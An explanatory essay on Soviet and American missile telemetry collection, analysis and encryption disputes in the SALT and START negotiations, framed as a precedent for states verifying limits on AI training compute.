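# Missile telemetry encryption in SALT and START, and what it implies for monitoring AI compute

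## What is missile telemetry, and why did each side want the other's?

Missile telemetry is the performance data a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. Its designers need this data to learn whether the missile works. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union also intercepted each other's telemetry because it helped them estimate how heavy a load a missile could carry and how many warheads it released. Starting in 1972, the two governments signed agreements limiting land-based intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs), and intercepted telemetry helped each side check the other's compliance. Soviet testers, however, had begun to encrypt some of their signals. The two sides argued over this encryption during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and the dispute shaped the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty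 (START), under which each side gave the other recordings of the telemetry from its tests.

This history is also relevant to AI. States that agreed to limit the training of AI models would have to monitor one another's AI compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run the models and the amount of calculation those chips perform. Signals detailed enough to reveal a forbidden training run would probably also reveal commercial and military secrets. Two hostile governments faced a similar problem with telemetry for decades and left extensive records of it.

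### What a test missile measures

*New START Treaty and Telemetry* (2010), by the US State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, lists acceleration, temperatures and the times of stage separation as typical measurements. A much longer list appears in Bernard (2004), *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a secret history written for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, and declassified in 2021. It describes sensors on nearly every working part of a missile: pressure gauges in the tanks, at the pump inlets and in the combustion chamber, flow meters, counters for turbine speed, and gauges for valve position, vibration and heat. Each sensor converts a physical quantity into an electrical signal and feeds one channel, and a transmitter combines the channels into a single radio signal. *Soviets Push Telemetry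 Bypass*, a press report from the time of the SALT II negotiations that survives in the CIA's files, gives a figure of about 50 channels for one ICBM test.

A few of those channels matter most to an outsider. Chamber pressure rises and falls with thrust, and fuel flow shows how fast the missile is losing mass. Acceleration depends on both thrust and the remaining mass. Stage separation appears as a sudden break in the record. The release of a warhead causes a fainter break, because it lightens the mechanism that carried it.

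A missile broadcasts these measurements during a test, even though anyone with an antenna might hear them, partly because some decisions cannot wait. Bernard mentions the most drastic, the decision to destroy a missile that has gone off course. The other reason is that a test may end in an explosion or at the bottom of the sea, leaving the designers with only what the missile has already transmitted. Brandwein's *Telemetry Analysis*, an article from the CIA's once-secret professional literature, describes the engineers gathered around long paper strips with one trace per channel. They have a key showing which trace records which measurement, and a list of calibrations for converting the height of a trace into units of pressure or flow. An eavesdropper gets the traces without the key or the calibrations.

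### Listening from outside

American analysts depended on such signals because they had few other sources. Smith explains in *CIA's Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* that the Soviet Union was a "denied area", closed to most human spying and ordinary military reconnaissance, so technical collection became the primary tool for judging its weapons. Diplomats later adopted a euphemism for such collection, national technical means (NTM), which refers to a state's own satellites, radars and listening posts, used to check a treaty without the other side's help. SALT I used the phrase without defining it, and Bernard (2016) suggests in *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* that the vagueness was probably intentional.

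Radio at these frequencies travels in a nearly straight line, so a ground station receives nothing until the missile climbs above its horizon, and by then much of the first stage's flight may be over. The collectors therefore wanted sites close to the launch pads. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, which is based on the declassified NSA history, only three ground sites were collecting useful missile telemetry between 1956 and 1958, all in Turkey. In 1958 the CIA opened a clandestine post at the Shah's hunting palace in northern Iran, and in 1964 it opened a second Iranian site much nearer to the main Soviet test range at Tyuratam, now better known as Baikonur. A station on Shemya, in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, covered warheads coming down on the Kamchatka peninsula. The first four intercepts of Soviet ICBM tests came in 1958, and there were fifteen the next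 year. One NSA analyst at the time reckoned that a good intercept was worth five million dollars.

Aircraft and ships filled gaps in the coverage of ground stations. In 1959, a U-2 spy plane flying along the Soviet-Iranian border picked up telemetry from the first stage of an ICBM, which no ground station could then receive. In the Pacific, according to Bernard's 2016 history, the Navy flew modified carrier bombers from Shemya, and two converted range ships, the *Arnold* and the *Vandenberg*, sailed several times a year when the United States expected a Soviet test.

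Satellites were the last means of collection to be added, and they made the most difference. Small satellites in low orbit, used from 1963, passed over their targets too briefly and picked up a confusing number of other signals. The CIA's Rhyolite satellites, first launched in 1970, flew in very high orbits and could listen almost continuously, even to a missile still on its pad. According to the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, Rhyolite covered the launch and the middle of the flight but gave poor results for re-entry, so the ships were still needed.

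The posts on land had a further weakness, because these "national" technical means depended on other countries to host them. Pakistan did not renew the lease on its site, which closed by 1970. Operations in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975 after an American arms embargo, and the CIA lost its Iranian sites after the 1979 revolution.

### From signal to weapon

What came out of the receivers was, in the words of an NSA engineer whom Bernard quotes, "noisy, degraded, incomplete, and imperfectly instrumented". The analyst's first job was to work out which trace was which. Brandwein starts from the fact that every missile must measure certain things, acceleration and chamber pressure among them, and that the laws of physics give each a characteristic shape. An engine with constant thrust pushes a missile that grows steadily lighter, so acceleration climbs along a hyperbola:

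*a* × (*K₁* − *t*) = *K₂*

Here *a* is acceleration and *t* is time. *K₁* is the stage's starting weight divided by the rate at which it burns propellant. *K₂* is the thrust divided by the same rate, a measure of engine quality that rocket engineers call specific impulse. A trace that fits the curve is probably acceleration. A trace that doesn't fit the curve but has the same small wobbles as the acceleration trace is probably chamber pressure, since pressure drives thrust. Analysts can identify many of the other traces by how they change when the engine shuts down. Pressures in the feed system fall to zero in well under a second, while the heavy turbine takes four to eight seconds to coast to a stop.

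An analyst can learn a lot from the acceleration trace alone, even without knowing its scale. In Brandwein's example, the first stage shuts down at 100 seconds, the missile coasts for five seconds, and the second stage burns for another 145, until 250 seconds. The analyst extends the second stage's acceleration curve, a hyperbola, beyond shutdown. The curve goes to infinity at 308 seconds, when the missile would weigh nothing if it had kept burning at the same rate. The 58 seconds between shutdown and that point represent the weight left at burnout, and the 145 seconds of burning represent the propellant used. The payload and empty stage together therefore weighed 58/145, or two-fifths, as much as the propellant.

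That is a ratio, which was fairly easy to work out. To get a weight in kilograms, which was harder, analysts looked for signs of the missile's physical size. Propellant sloshing in a tank oscillates at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the acceleration. The long pipe that carries propellant past the lower tank vibrates like an organ pipe, at a lower pitch the longer it is, and its length roughly matches the tank's. Analysts could set the accelerometer's scale for the whole flight from a single intercept before lift-off, because on the pad it reads exactly one *g*, the pull of gravity. When Brandwein wrote, such intercepts were rare, because they depended on the atmosphere occasionally bending the signal round the curve of the earth. A satellite that could pick up signals from the pad presumably made them routine. Once an analyst knows the tank size and the burning time, they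 can calculate the flow rate and multiply it by *K₁* and *K₂* to get weight and thrust.

Arms controllers cared most about throw-weight, the useful weight a missile can deliver: warheads, the mechanism that releases them, and decoys. The last step of the estimate can be shown with illustrative numbers. Suppose the final stage's engine has a thrust of 200 kilonewtons, and the accelerometer reads 50 metres per second squared just before cut-off. The missile is above the atmosphere at that point, so there is no drag to allow for.

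- Mass at cut-off: 200,000 N ÷ 50 m/s² = 4,000 kg
- Less the empty stage: 4,000 kg − 1,000 kg = 3,000 kg of throw-weight

If the true thrust is 210 kilonewtons, 5% above the estimate, the mass at cut-off becomes 4,200 kg and the throw-weight 3,200 kg. The throw-weight estimate was therefore off by 200 kg, or nearly 7% of the original answer. The percentage error grows because subtracting the empty stage reduces the total but not the error. A 10% error in the estimated weight of the empty stage would shift the result by another 100 kg.

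Errors of that size matter when a treaty sets narrow limits. SALT II set a 5% limit on certain changes to existing missiles, including changes in throw-weight. START's threshold was looser. The State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, an annex to that treaty, counts a missile as a new type on grounds of throw-weight only if throw-weight rises by 21% or more and the first stage also changes length by at least 5%. An analyst who compares two tests of the same missile can estimate the change in throw-weight more accurately than the worked example suggests, because a mistaken thrust distorts both estimates in the same direction and much of the error cancels. If the missile has a new engine, the errors no longer cancel in this way.

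American specialists had studied telemetry from the Soviet SS-6 rocket for a decade before they could see the rocket itself, at the 1967 Paris Air Show. *The Case of the SS-6*, a CIA post-mortem by Wonus, reports that they had got the propellant combination, the thrust and the weight wrong. The intercepted data had been adequate, but the analysts had filled gaps by assuming American design practices. Level sensors showed how fast the liquid dropped in the central stage's two tanks, and the analysts assumed that the tanks had equal diameters, as they would in an American rocket, which gave a mixture ratio of 1 to 1. The lower tank was in fact narrower, the true ratio was about 1.6 to 1, and the fuel was probably kerosene, as Soviet announcements had implied. The analysts still got the payload right, because they had read the second stage's performance correctly. Telemetry intercepted without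 Soviet cooperation could therefore support an estimate of payload, the number that mattered most for treaties, but it left plenty of room for argument about the rocket's other characteristics.

### Ways of keeping the data back

A tester who dislikes being overheard has several options, and every one of them costs something.

Encryption is the obvious way to hide telemetry. *Terms and Their Definitions* describes it as a reversible transformation that makes the information look random. The tester keeps broadcasting, and his own engineers, who hold the key, can read everything live. Encryption requires extra equipment on board and keys that must be made and guarded, and a break in reception can throw the decoding out of step. It is also conspicuous, because the rival receives a strong signal that he cannot read and knows that somebody chose to hide it. A tester can also choose to encrypt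 only some channels, which is harder to object to and may do nearly as much harm to the rival's monitoring. An American official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* said that the Soviets used a one-time code that was all but impossible to break. He said that losing the fuel-flow channel, for example, would make range, throw-weight and launch weight all hard to determine.

With encapsulation, the missile records its measurements on board instead of transmitting them, and the tester recovers them in a capsule after the flight. This leaves no signal for the other side to intercept. But the range officer loses the live readings he needs for safety, and the capsule has to survive the fall and be found. An explosion may also destroy the recording, just when the engineers most want to know what happened. Recovery is easier on a range that ends on land, as the Soviet one did on Kamchatka, than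 on one that ends in the open ocean.

A subtler method is to leave the data unencrypted but make the signal hard to receive. The tester lowers the transmission power or aims a narrow beam at his own stations. His rival receives a weak signal or none and cannot be sure whether this was deliberate, which helps a tester who has promised not to conceal data. But the tester's own reception also suffers. The missile pitches, rolls and sheds stages, so a narrow beam is easy to lose, and fewer stations can serve as backups. Jamming his own frequencies would harm his reception in much the same way.

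Finally, the tester can choose not to take a measurement. That leaves nothing to intercept, decode or steal, and the only trace is a channel missing from the record. But his own engineers also learn nothing from the instrument they left off. Nobody would develop a new missile this way. It is more practical for the twentieth test of a proven design, when the builders already know how the engine behaves.

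A listener cannot distinguish encapsulation from not measuring, since neither transmits a signal. Anyone drafting a rule against concealment therefore has to decide whether to forbid a method, such as encryption, or to require a result. Radar and optical tracking still work despite all these measures, because they follow the missile's path without relying on its transmissions. They can show where the missile went and how fast, but without telemetry it is much harder to learn what happened in its tanks and engines.

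### One reading, two purposes

Anyone who has the 3,000 kg figure from the worked example can use it to check whether the missile stays within its treaty limit, and also to work out how many warheads of what size the missile could carry. No version of the figure would allow only the treaty check.

American worry about Soviet missiles in the 1970s was based on numbers like these. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) recounts that some intelligence projections gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s, and that one influential argument relied on comparing the combined throw-weight of the launchers each side would have left after an exchange of strikes. A missile with spare throw-weight has room for more warheads later.

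Much of the rest of the signal had little to do with treaties. Bernard lists accuracy, reliability, fuel composition and the developers' problems among the things analysts wanted to learn from Soviet tests. The answers went to policy makers and treaty negotiators, and telemetry and other intercepted signals also helped engineers design jammers and radar warning equipment. Some of the information was useful in ways no one had planned. The Space Review repeats a remark by William Pickering, director of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, that intercepted Soviet space telemetry had saved the American space programme several hundred million dollars, though he never put it in writing. Anything a monitored signal reveals beyond whether the treaty is being kept is collateral information, and protecting it is the tester's main argument for encryption.

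Telemetry could ease fears about Soviet missiles as well as raise them. In the late 1950s, during the debate in Washington over a supposed "missile gap", telemetry suggested that the Soviet ICBM was still in development and progressing at a measured pace. Satellite photographs later confirmed that the Soviet Union had deployed only four, not the hundreds some had feared.

Nearly all the detailed public histories are American and describe American collection. Bernard reasonably takes the telemetry provisions of the SALT agreements as evidence that both sides valued the telemetry they intercepted, but these documents are not enough to establish how well Soviet analysts interpreted American tests.

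### The agreements

Four agreements dealt with telemetry, directly or by implication. The last, New START, entered into force on 5 February 2011. Its single five-year extension ran to February 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *The New START Treaty*, 2022).

| Agreement | Dates | Bearing on telemetry |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | Signed May 1972, in force October 1972 | Bans deliberate concealment that impedes checking by NTM; the ban does not name telemetry |
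| SALT II | Signed June 1979, never ratified | Allows encryption, except where it impedes verification |
| START | Signed July 1991, expired December 2009 | Requires open broadcast, with limited exceptions, and an exchange of recordings |
| New START | Signed April 2010, expired February 2026 | Provides for exchange of recordings from up to five launches a year |

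## How did encryption become a dispute in the SALT II talks?

SALT I gave the United States two possible grounds for objecting to encrypted telemetry, although its text mentioned neither telemetry nor encryption. In Article V of the Interim Agreement, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means (NTM) and not to use "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" by those means.

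The ban on interference fits encryption poorly, because interfering with a listening post means jamming or damaging it, and a country that encrypts its own telemetry does neither. The ban on concealment fits better, but it covers only measures that impede verification of something the agreement limits. SALT I limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, which satellites could photograph and count. The Soviet Union could therefore concede that encryption was concealment and still deny that it broke the rule.

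American officials answered with a broader reading. According to *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, they held that neither side could conceal its weapons development more rigorously than it had when SALT I was signed. On that view, any encryption the Soviets added after May 1972 was a breach, regardless of what the data would have shown. The text only partly supports this reading. Article V exempts existing practices, but it lists only construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul, and it does not forbid new concealment that does not impede verification.

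A government with a complaint could take it to the treaty's Standing Consultative Commission. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, described its work in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The commission could consider compliance and "unintended interference" with NTM, and either side could volunteer information to reassure the other. It met in private, and neither side could publish the proceedings without the other's consent. Buchheim thought this privacy had made the exchanges more candid. But each government sent its own commissioner and there was no neutral member, so the commission could resolve a dispute only if both governments agreed.

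### When Soviet encryption began

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a private meeting in June 1979 between President Jimmy Carter and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Carter said that until quite recently the Soviet Union had never encrypted data from missiles covered by SALT, and had formally encrypted data only from the SS-20. He added that encryption on strategic missiles had caused great concern in the previous few months.

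The SS-20 was an intermediate-range missile, so SALT did not cover it. It still mattered to SALT because it used the first two stages of the SS-16, an ICBM that Washington wanted the new treaty to ban.

The officials quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* gave a slightly different account, in which the United States had already complained in the treaty commission about encrypted tests under SALT I, and the Soviets had then stopped encrypting until the most recent tests. The two accounts are compatible if the early complaint concerned the SS-20, but the officials did not name the missile. If they were right about the pause, Soviet engineers could manage without encryption when their government wanted to avoid a dispute. Moscow also learned from the complaint that encryption was hurting American analysts.

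The Soviets may also have learned through espionage that Rhyolite satellites were collecting missile telemetry. Christopher Boyce was a clerk at TRW, the Californian company that built the satellites. Beginning in 1975, his friend Andrew Daulton Lee sold secret documents from TRW to Soviet officers in Mexico City. Police arrested both men in January 1977.

The dates support this explanation only in part. Flight tests of the SS-20 began in 1974, so if encryption started with the first of them, it preceded the first sale. The encrypted test that set off the SALT II dispute took place on 29 July 1978, eighteen months after the arrests. The leak could have encouraged the Soviets to extend encryption to ICBMs. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* cites an American weapons expert who said they had begun work on a related technique after discovering how much the United States depended on telemetry. But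 he was inferring Soviet motives, and he did not mention Boyce or Lee. The sale of a KH-11 satellite manual in the same period explains even less, since the KH-11 took photographs.

Missile testers could have thought of encrypting telemetry without a spy's help. In July 1972, two months after SALT I was signed, the telemetry analyst David Brandwein warned a senior CIA colleague that the US Air Force might encrypt American telemetry. "I am really worried about this," wrote Brandwein (1972) in *Note to Mr. Duckett From David S. Brandwein*, and he wanted somebody to change the Air Force's mind. He presumably feared that the Soviets would do the same.

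### The argument in Washington

In July 1977 the Carter administration's Special Coordination Committee, a White House body, decided to push for a ban on all forms of telemetry denial, including encapsulation. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, led the discussion. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records one reservation, from Admiral Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, who was not yet sure that the United States should propose the ban to the Soviets.

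The summary gives no reason why Turner, who later became the ban's main champion, hesitated. But a CIA director had an obvious reason to be cautious, because arguing that a particular signal must stay readable reveals that your side can receive it and finds it useful. A detailed rule would have revealed a good deal about American collection, while a vague one would have been hard to enforce. A ban would also have bound the United States. Carter could truthfully tell Brezhnev in 1979 that his country did not encrypt its telemetry, but Brandwein's note suggests that the armed services might have wanted to keep the option.

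How much telemetry the Americans needed depended on what the treaty limited. At the same 1977 meeting, officials adopted a very strict definition under which a new booster, a different payload or a change in guidance would each be enough to make an ICBM a "new type". To check compliance with this rule, analysts would want to read almost every channel, including the ones that revealed accuracy. With a looser definition, the Soviets could argue that some channels were irrelevant to the treaty, and by 1979 they were making that argument about accuracy.

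In the summer of 1978, the negotiators were still discussing limits on the insides of missiles. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, in Geneva on 12 July. Vance's proposal, reproduced in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, would have let each side flight-test one new type of ICBM, but neither could deploy a new type before the end of 1985. The exempted missile could carry at most ten warheads, and neither side could increase the maximum number on an existing type. The American definition would also have restricted changes to individual stages and to the mechanism that released the warheads.

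The next day, Gromyko accepted a limit on warhead numbers as a sound principle, but he tied it to American concessions on cruise missiles, the Soviet Backfire bomber and the timing of reductions. Photographs of silos could not show whether a missile complied with such limits, but readings from its flight tests could help. The encrypted test of 29 July took place sixteen days after Gromyko's remark.

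American negotiators first tried a modest solution. Vance was in Moscow from 21 to 24 October, according to the document list in the State Department's *July–December 1978*. *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978), in the *Boston Globe*, reported that the Soviets rejected a proposal there for a common written understanding of which test data a side could scramble.

After that refusal, Beecher's sources said, Turner called for a total ban. He warned the White House that without one he would be "duty bound" to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. The threat was serious because ratification needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators, and many of them would rely on the CIA director's view of verification.

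A total ban would also have made violations easier to prove. Encryption is easy to spot, so any encrypted signal would have been proof enough, whereas under a partial ban the United States would first have had to show that the hidden channels mattered. But the Soviets had just turned down a partial ban, and there was little reason to expect them to accept a total one. The administration also had a lot to lose by holding out, because the two sides had already settled most of the major points in a 62-page draft, according to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*.

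By then the dispute was public, and Vance needed a result he could defend to hostile senators. *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* describes how an aide critical of SALT II steered a reporter towards the story and later supplied details. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) credits Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, with first revealing the issue at the end of 1978, though Beecher's article of 5 December was already quite detailed.

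### Geneva, December 1978

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva on 21 December. The Soviet side had been claiming that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. This claim was a bigger obstacle than any disagreement over wording, because it would have let the Soviets sign a rule against harmful encryption and then encrypt everything, arguing that hiding irrelevant data could not impede verification.

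Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that on 22 December he told Gromyko he had understood him to say the day before that the two sides could agree on the principle that neither would deny telemetry in a way that impeded verification. Vance then repeated the American draft as a statement of that principle. Gromyko defended his own draft, which depended on the word "provided". He said that the word committed the Soviet Union to an obligation, and that the treaty commission could consider any dispute over its compliance.

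The telegram quotes only the word "provided" from the Soviet draft, but that word suggests a conditional permission, under which a side may encrypt as long as doing so does not impede verification. The American principle had the same condition but started from a prohibition. The logical difference is small, perhaps nonexistent, but the starting point can matter in a dispute over a particular test. If encryption is permitted by default, the testing side can wait for the other side to prove that it impedes verification, and the other side may have to discuss its own intelligence to do so.

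Vance noticed that Gromyko had not expressly acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification, or directly withdrawn the claim that telemetry was irrelevant. Vance intended to get the acknowledgement. He left the drafting to the heads of the two delegations, Ralph Earle and Viktor Karpov, and told Gromyko that any change in the American wording would need Carter's approval.

The next morning's meeting lasted three hours, mostly with the two ministers alone and without interpreters. The mood had soured. Vance (1978), in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*, reported that he had read out the relevant paragraph of his instructions in private session, stating that the practice of 29 July would impede verification *even under the Soviet language*. Gromyko did not contradict him, reaffirmed that he accepted the modified text, and said he would recommend it to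 the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee.

Other issues went badly that morning, including the treatment of unarmed cruise missiles. Carter wrote on his copy of the message, "They seem not to want an agreement at this time."

### What Gromyko's silence was worth

Vance had some reason to be satisfied. He had cited a real test that both governments knew about and said that encryption like that would be banned under the treaty. The Soviet foreign minister could have objected if he disagreed. If the Soviets later encrypted a test in the same way, the United States could remind them of the conversation.

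Gromyko's silence was still much weaker than an agreed text. He may have stayed silent because he agreed. He may equally have lacked the authority to agree, or seen no point in arguing about an old test when he already had wording he liked. A signature would have removed that doubt. The Politburo was also going to consider the modified language, and nothing in Vance's message shows that Gromyko promised to pass on the American interpretation with it. The evidence for the silence is thin too, because the State Department's historians found no other record of the meeting and Vance had an interest in reporting that Gromyko did not object.

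The statement also gave an example instead of the rule the negotiators needed. It did not specify which channels had to stay readable or how much encryption was too much. If a later test encrypted a different set of channels, a Soviet commissioner could say that this was not the practice of 29 July. Under the usual principles of treaty interpretation, the agreed text comes first, and negotiators' remarks are mainly useful when the text is unclear.

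The Americans had faced a similar problem in 1972, when the two sides could not agree on how large a missile had to be to count as "heavy" and the American delegation read out its own definition. The Soviet Union later deployed the SS-19, which was far larger than that definition allowed, and the United States had no good legal grounds for complaint because the Soviets had never accepted the definition. Gromyko's silence was better than an outright refusal, but whether the difference mattered would depend on how the Soviets behaved.

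The early signs were poor. According to *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals*, Soviet testers again encoded signals from an SS-18, their largest ICBM, in December 1978. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* dates the test to the time of Vance's meeting with Gromyko. This may not have been a deliberate snub, since SALT II was still unsigned and the testers, who had to install the encryption equipment before launch, may have planned the flight well before the ministers discussed the new wording.

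Washington protested anyway, warning Moscow that concealing data in the same way would violate the new treaty, according to officials cited in *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. The Soviets had not yet replied. The same report calls the provision Gromyko had accepted "ambiguous", and some officials were already criticising the administration's handling of it. The exchanges continued into the spring. The State Department's *Index* to its records on the Soviet Union lists three more documents linking Brezhnev with telemetry encryption before the June summit.

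Edward Rowny, an army general who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that in December 1978 "we gave in to a 'Catch 22'" on encryption. He includes it among the concessions that turned him against SALT II. The phrase fits because the United States could object only to encryption that hid relevant data, but encryption prevented it from seeing whether the data were relevant. Rowny perhaps overstated the problem. An analyst who had followed earlier, unencrypted tests of the same missile might notice which readings had disappeared, though this would help much less with a new design.

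### Iran and the "tape bucket"

The loss of the Iranian listening posts in early 1979 made the weak wording more worrying. The Americans now had fewer ways to collect the unencrypted channels, so each channel the Soviets encrypted was a greater loss. Fixing one problem would not fix the other, because new listening posts could not decode encrypted signals, and a Soviet promise to transmit without encryption would not help if the Americans were out of range.

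The administration hoped to fill part of the gap with U-2 aircraft. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* reports that the administration had planned to fly them from Pakistan, but that a decision to cut off aid to the country because of its nuclear programme put those plans in doubt. The aircraft were also a poor substitute for ground stations. One official called their antenna gain, a measure of sensitivity, minimal by comparison, and said the United States would have to know well in advance when a test was coming.

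Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, went much further, telling the Coalition for Peace through Strength that the administration's claims about verification were a fraud. He said the Iranian posts had watched around the clock and could alert other satellites and the aircraft in Alaska. In his view, the U-2s could not stay up all day or carry the tons of equipment that had been in Iran, and mountains would block the view from Turkey. He thought no satellite could provide the missing evidence until the end of the treaty period. Graham gave little credit to the Rhyolite satellites already in orbit, but his point about early warning is stronger, since a ship or aircraft is of little use if it arrives after the test.

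Reports emerged in April 1979 that the Soviets were developing a way to avoid broadcasting telemetry altogether. *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* cited anonymous American officials who described a "tape bucket". After a stage separated, the missile would eject a capsule holding the recorded telemetry from that part of the flight. The capsule would open a parachute and home on a beacon, and the re-entry vehicles would carry the data from the final phase down to the target area. The officials said only that the Soviets *may* have tried the system on an ICBM.

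If the tape bucket worked, a rule against encryption alone would have been nearly useless, because a tester could obey it by transmitting nothing. The White House committee had included encapsulation in its 1977 plans for this reason, and the principle Vance put to Gromyko in December also concerned the denial of telemetry in general. But officials complained in April that the draft did not specifically rule out the tape bucket, which let the treaty's critics argue that the United States had spent months haggling over encryption while the Soviets prepared to bypass any limits on it.

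### The Vienna summit

Carter raised both encryption and the lost posts with Brezhnev at their private meeting in Vienna, on the day they were to sign SALT II. He first pointed out that American missiles flew over the ocean, where the Soviet Union could monitor them without obstacles, while the United States had needed stations in countries near the Soviet border. Now that it had lost the ones in Iran, it wanted to fly aircraft over Turkey. Carter asked Brezhnev either to tell the Turkish government that Moscow did not object, or to let the Americans say so without contradicting them.

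Brezhnev read from a typed brief that his interpreter had picked out. He said the two sides had agreed from the beginning to verify by national technical means, and the United States now seemed to want to change that principle by adding cooperative measures. He did not reject all such measures, some of which were already in SALT II. But he said the Soviet position on the flights would not change even if Washington offered to let Soviet aircraft fly from Cuba in return, because the two powers could not trade in the sovereign rights of other states. When Carter pressed him and mentioned the Senate, Brezhnev promised only to think about it further.

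The record of this reply comes from the State Department, and a typed brief gives the official position but not the whole motive. Still, it suggests why the Soviets objected to the telemetry demand. If each side verifies with whatever it can gather for itself, a country testing missiles has no general duty to make that gathering easy. A promise to transmit telemetry unencrypted would require it to help the other side monitor its tests.

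Carter's statements about the Iranian stations cannot have reassured the Soviets much either. He told Brezhnev that the stations had not been a secret operation and had served only to verify SALT, but the CIA had secretly opened the first one in 1958, fourteen years before there was a SALT agreement to verify. Soviet officials had good reason to think that the Americans also wanted telemetry for ordinary military intelligence.

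Brezhnev's brief covered the Turkish flights but contained no reply to Carter's complaint about encryption. The two men signed SALT II later that day. Article XV included the conditional rule on telemetry, but the two sides had not agreed on a list of the measurements it protected.

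## What did SALT II forbid, and did the Soviet Union break the rule?

SALT II allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry unless the encryption made it harder for the other side to verify compliance with the treaty. In January 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of breaking this rule, and the Soviets insisted that they had kept it. Neither government had a good way to prove its case because of how the treaty was worded.

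### The telemetry clause

*SALT II Text* (1979) includes Article XV, which contains the verification rules, and the agreed notes that Carter and Brezhnev signed alongside the treaty. Like SALT I, Article XV barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means or using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification". Most of the new material was in the notes, one of which applied the ban on concealment to every provision of the treaty, "including provisions associated with testing".

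Another note, the Second Common Understanding to paragraph 3, deals with telemetry. It begins by leaving each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption", so encrypting a signal was not in itself a violation. The final text kept the conditional permission that Gromyko had defended in December 1978.

As an exception, neither side may engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information, such as through the use of telemetry encryption". The words "such as" make encryption only one example, so transmitting a signal too weak to receive could also count as denial. So could the "tape bucket", which records everything on board, though a tester who used one might argue that the treaty did not require him to broadcast.

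The word "deliberate" covers the motive for encrypting as well as the act, because a separate note defines concealment measures as those "carried out deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification". A tester could claim that he encrypted to keep accuracy data from foreign military planners, and that any harm to verification was a side effect.

The exception applied only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". "Impedes" is weaker than "prevents", so the Americans did not have to show that checking a limit had become impossible. But the clause did not define how much harder checking had to become or who would decide. It also protected a telemetry reading only if verifying some limit in the treaty depended on it.

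### The limits that depended on telemetry

SALT II capped the number of launchers, which could be verified with little telemetry, but it also restricted the missiles themselves, and verifying those limits depended much more on intercepted test data.

| Limit in SALT II | Test readings that would help to check it |
|---|---|
| No ICBM with a launch-weight or throw-weight above that of the heaviest ICBM deployed in June 1979 | Acceleration, chamber pressure, fuel flow |
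| No SLBM heavier, on either measure, than the heaviest "light" ICBM | Acceleration, chamber pressure, fuel flow |
| Only one new type of ICBM for each side, and that a light one | All of these, plus stage separations and signs of tank size |
| No more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than it had carried in tests by 1 May 1979 | Small breaks in acceleration as the warheads leave |
| On an existing type with one warhead and a device for aiming it, a warhead weighing at least half the throw-weight | Acceleration before and after release |

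The rule on new types caused the most trouble. A missile counted as new if it differed from the ICBMs tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in the type of propellant in any stage, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed a ban on all new types, which the Soviets refused. The compromise let the Americans go ahead with their planned MX missile. Ralph Earle, who led the American delegation at the end of the talks, later called the rule only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington had wanted.

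The one permitted new missile could change during its early tests. But over the last twelve of its first 25 launches, or the last twelve before deployment if that came sooner, none of the four measurements could vary by more than 10% between any two flights. After that, they had to stay within 5% of the established value. An outsider needed usable readings from a dozen flights to check this directly.

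SALT II also allowed a missile to be more than 5% lighter than its predecessor if the whole difference came from carrying fewer warheads or decoys and correspondingly less propellant. An analyst who measured a missile's throw-weight at 8% below its predecessor's therefore had to find out why it had fallen before calling it a violation.

The treaty defined its weight ceilings by reference to two Soviet missiles instead of in kilograms. It identified the SS-19 as the heaviest light ICBM and the SS-18 as the heaviest ICBM of all. American analysts therefore had to estimate the weights of both the reference missile and the suspected one, and an error in either estimate could make a legal missile look illegal.

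### Three ways to encrypt a test

SALT II did not limit accuracy, so the clause allowed a tester to encrypt only the channels that show how accurately the guidance system is working. But guidance systems rely on accelerometers, and acceleration is also the most useful reading for estimating throw-weight. If the tester broadcasts no other acceleration data, encrypting those channels also hides data that the treaty protects.

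Suppose the tester encrypts only the fuel flow. This looks like a violation, because launch-weight and throw-weight are much harder to estimate without it. The tester can reply that his rival can still work out the weights from acceleration and chamber pressure. If the rival's estimate is as accurate as before, the encryption has not impeded verification. If the estimate's margin of error has grown from 4% to 8%, the rival can no longer check a 5% limit. Whether the tester has broken the rule therefore depends on how good the rival's antennas and analysts are, which the tester does not know and the rival will not tell him.

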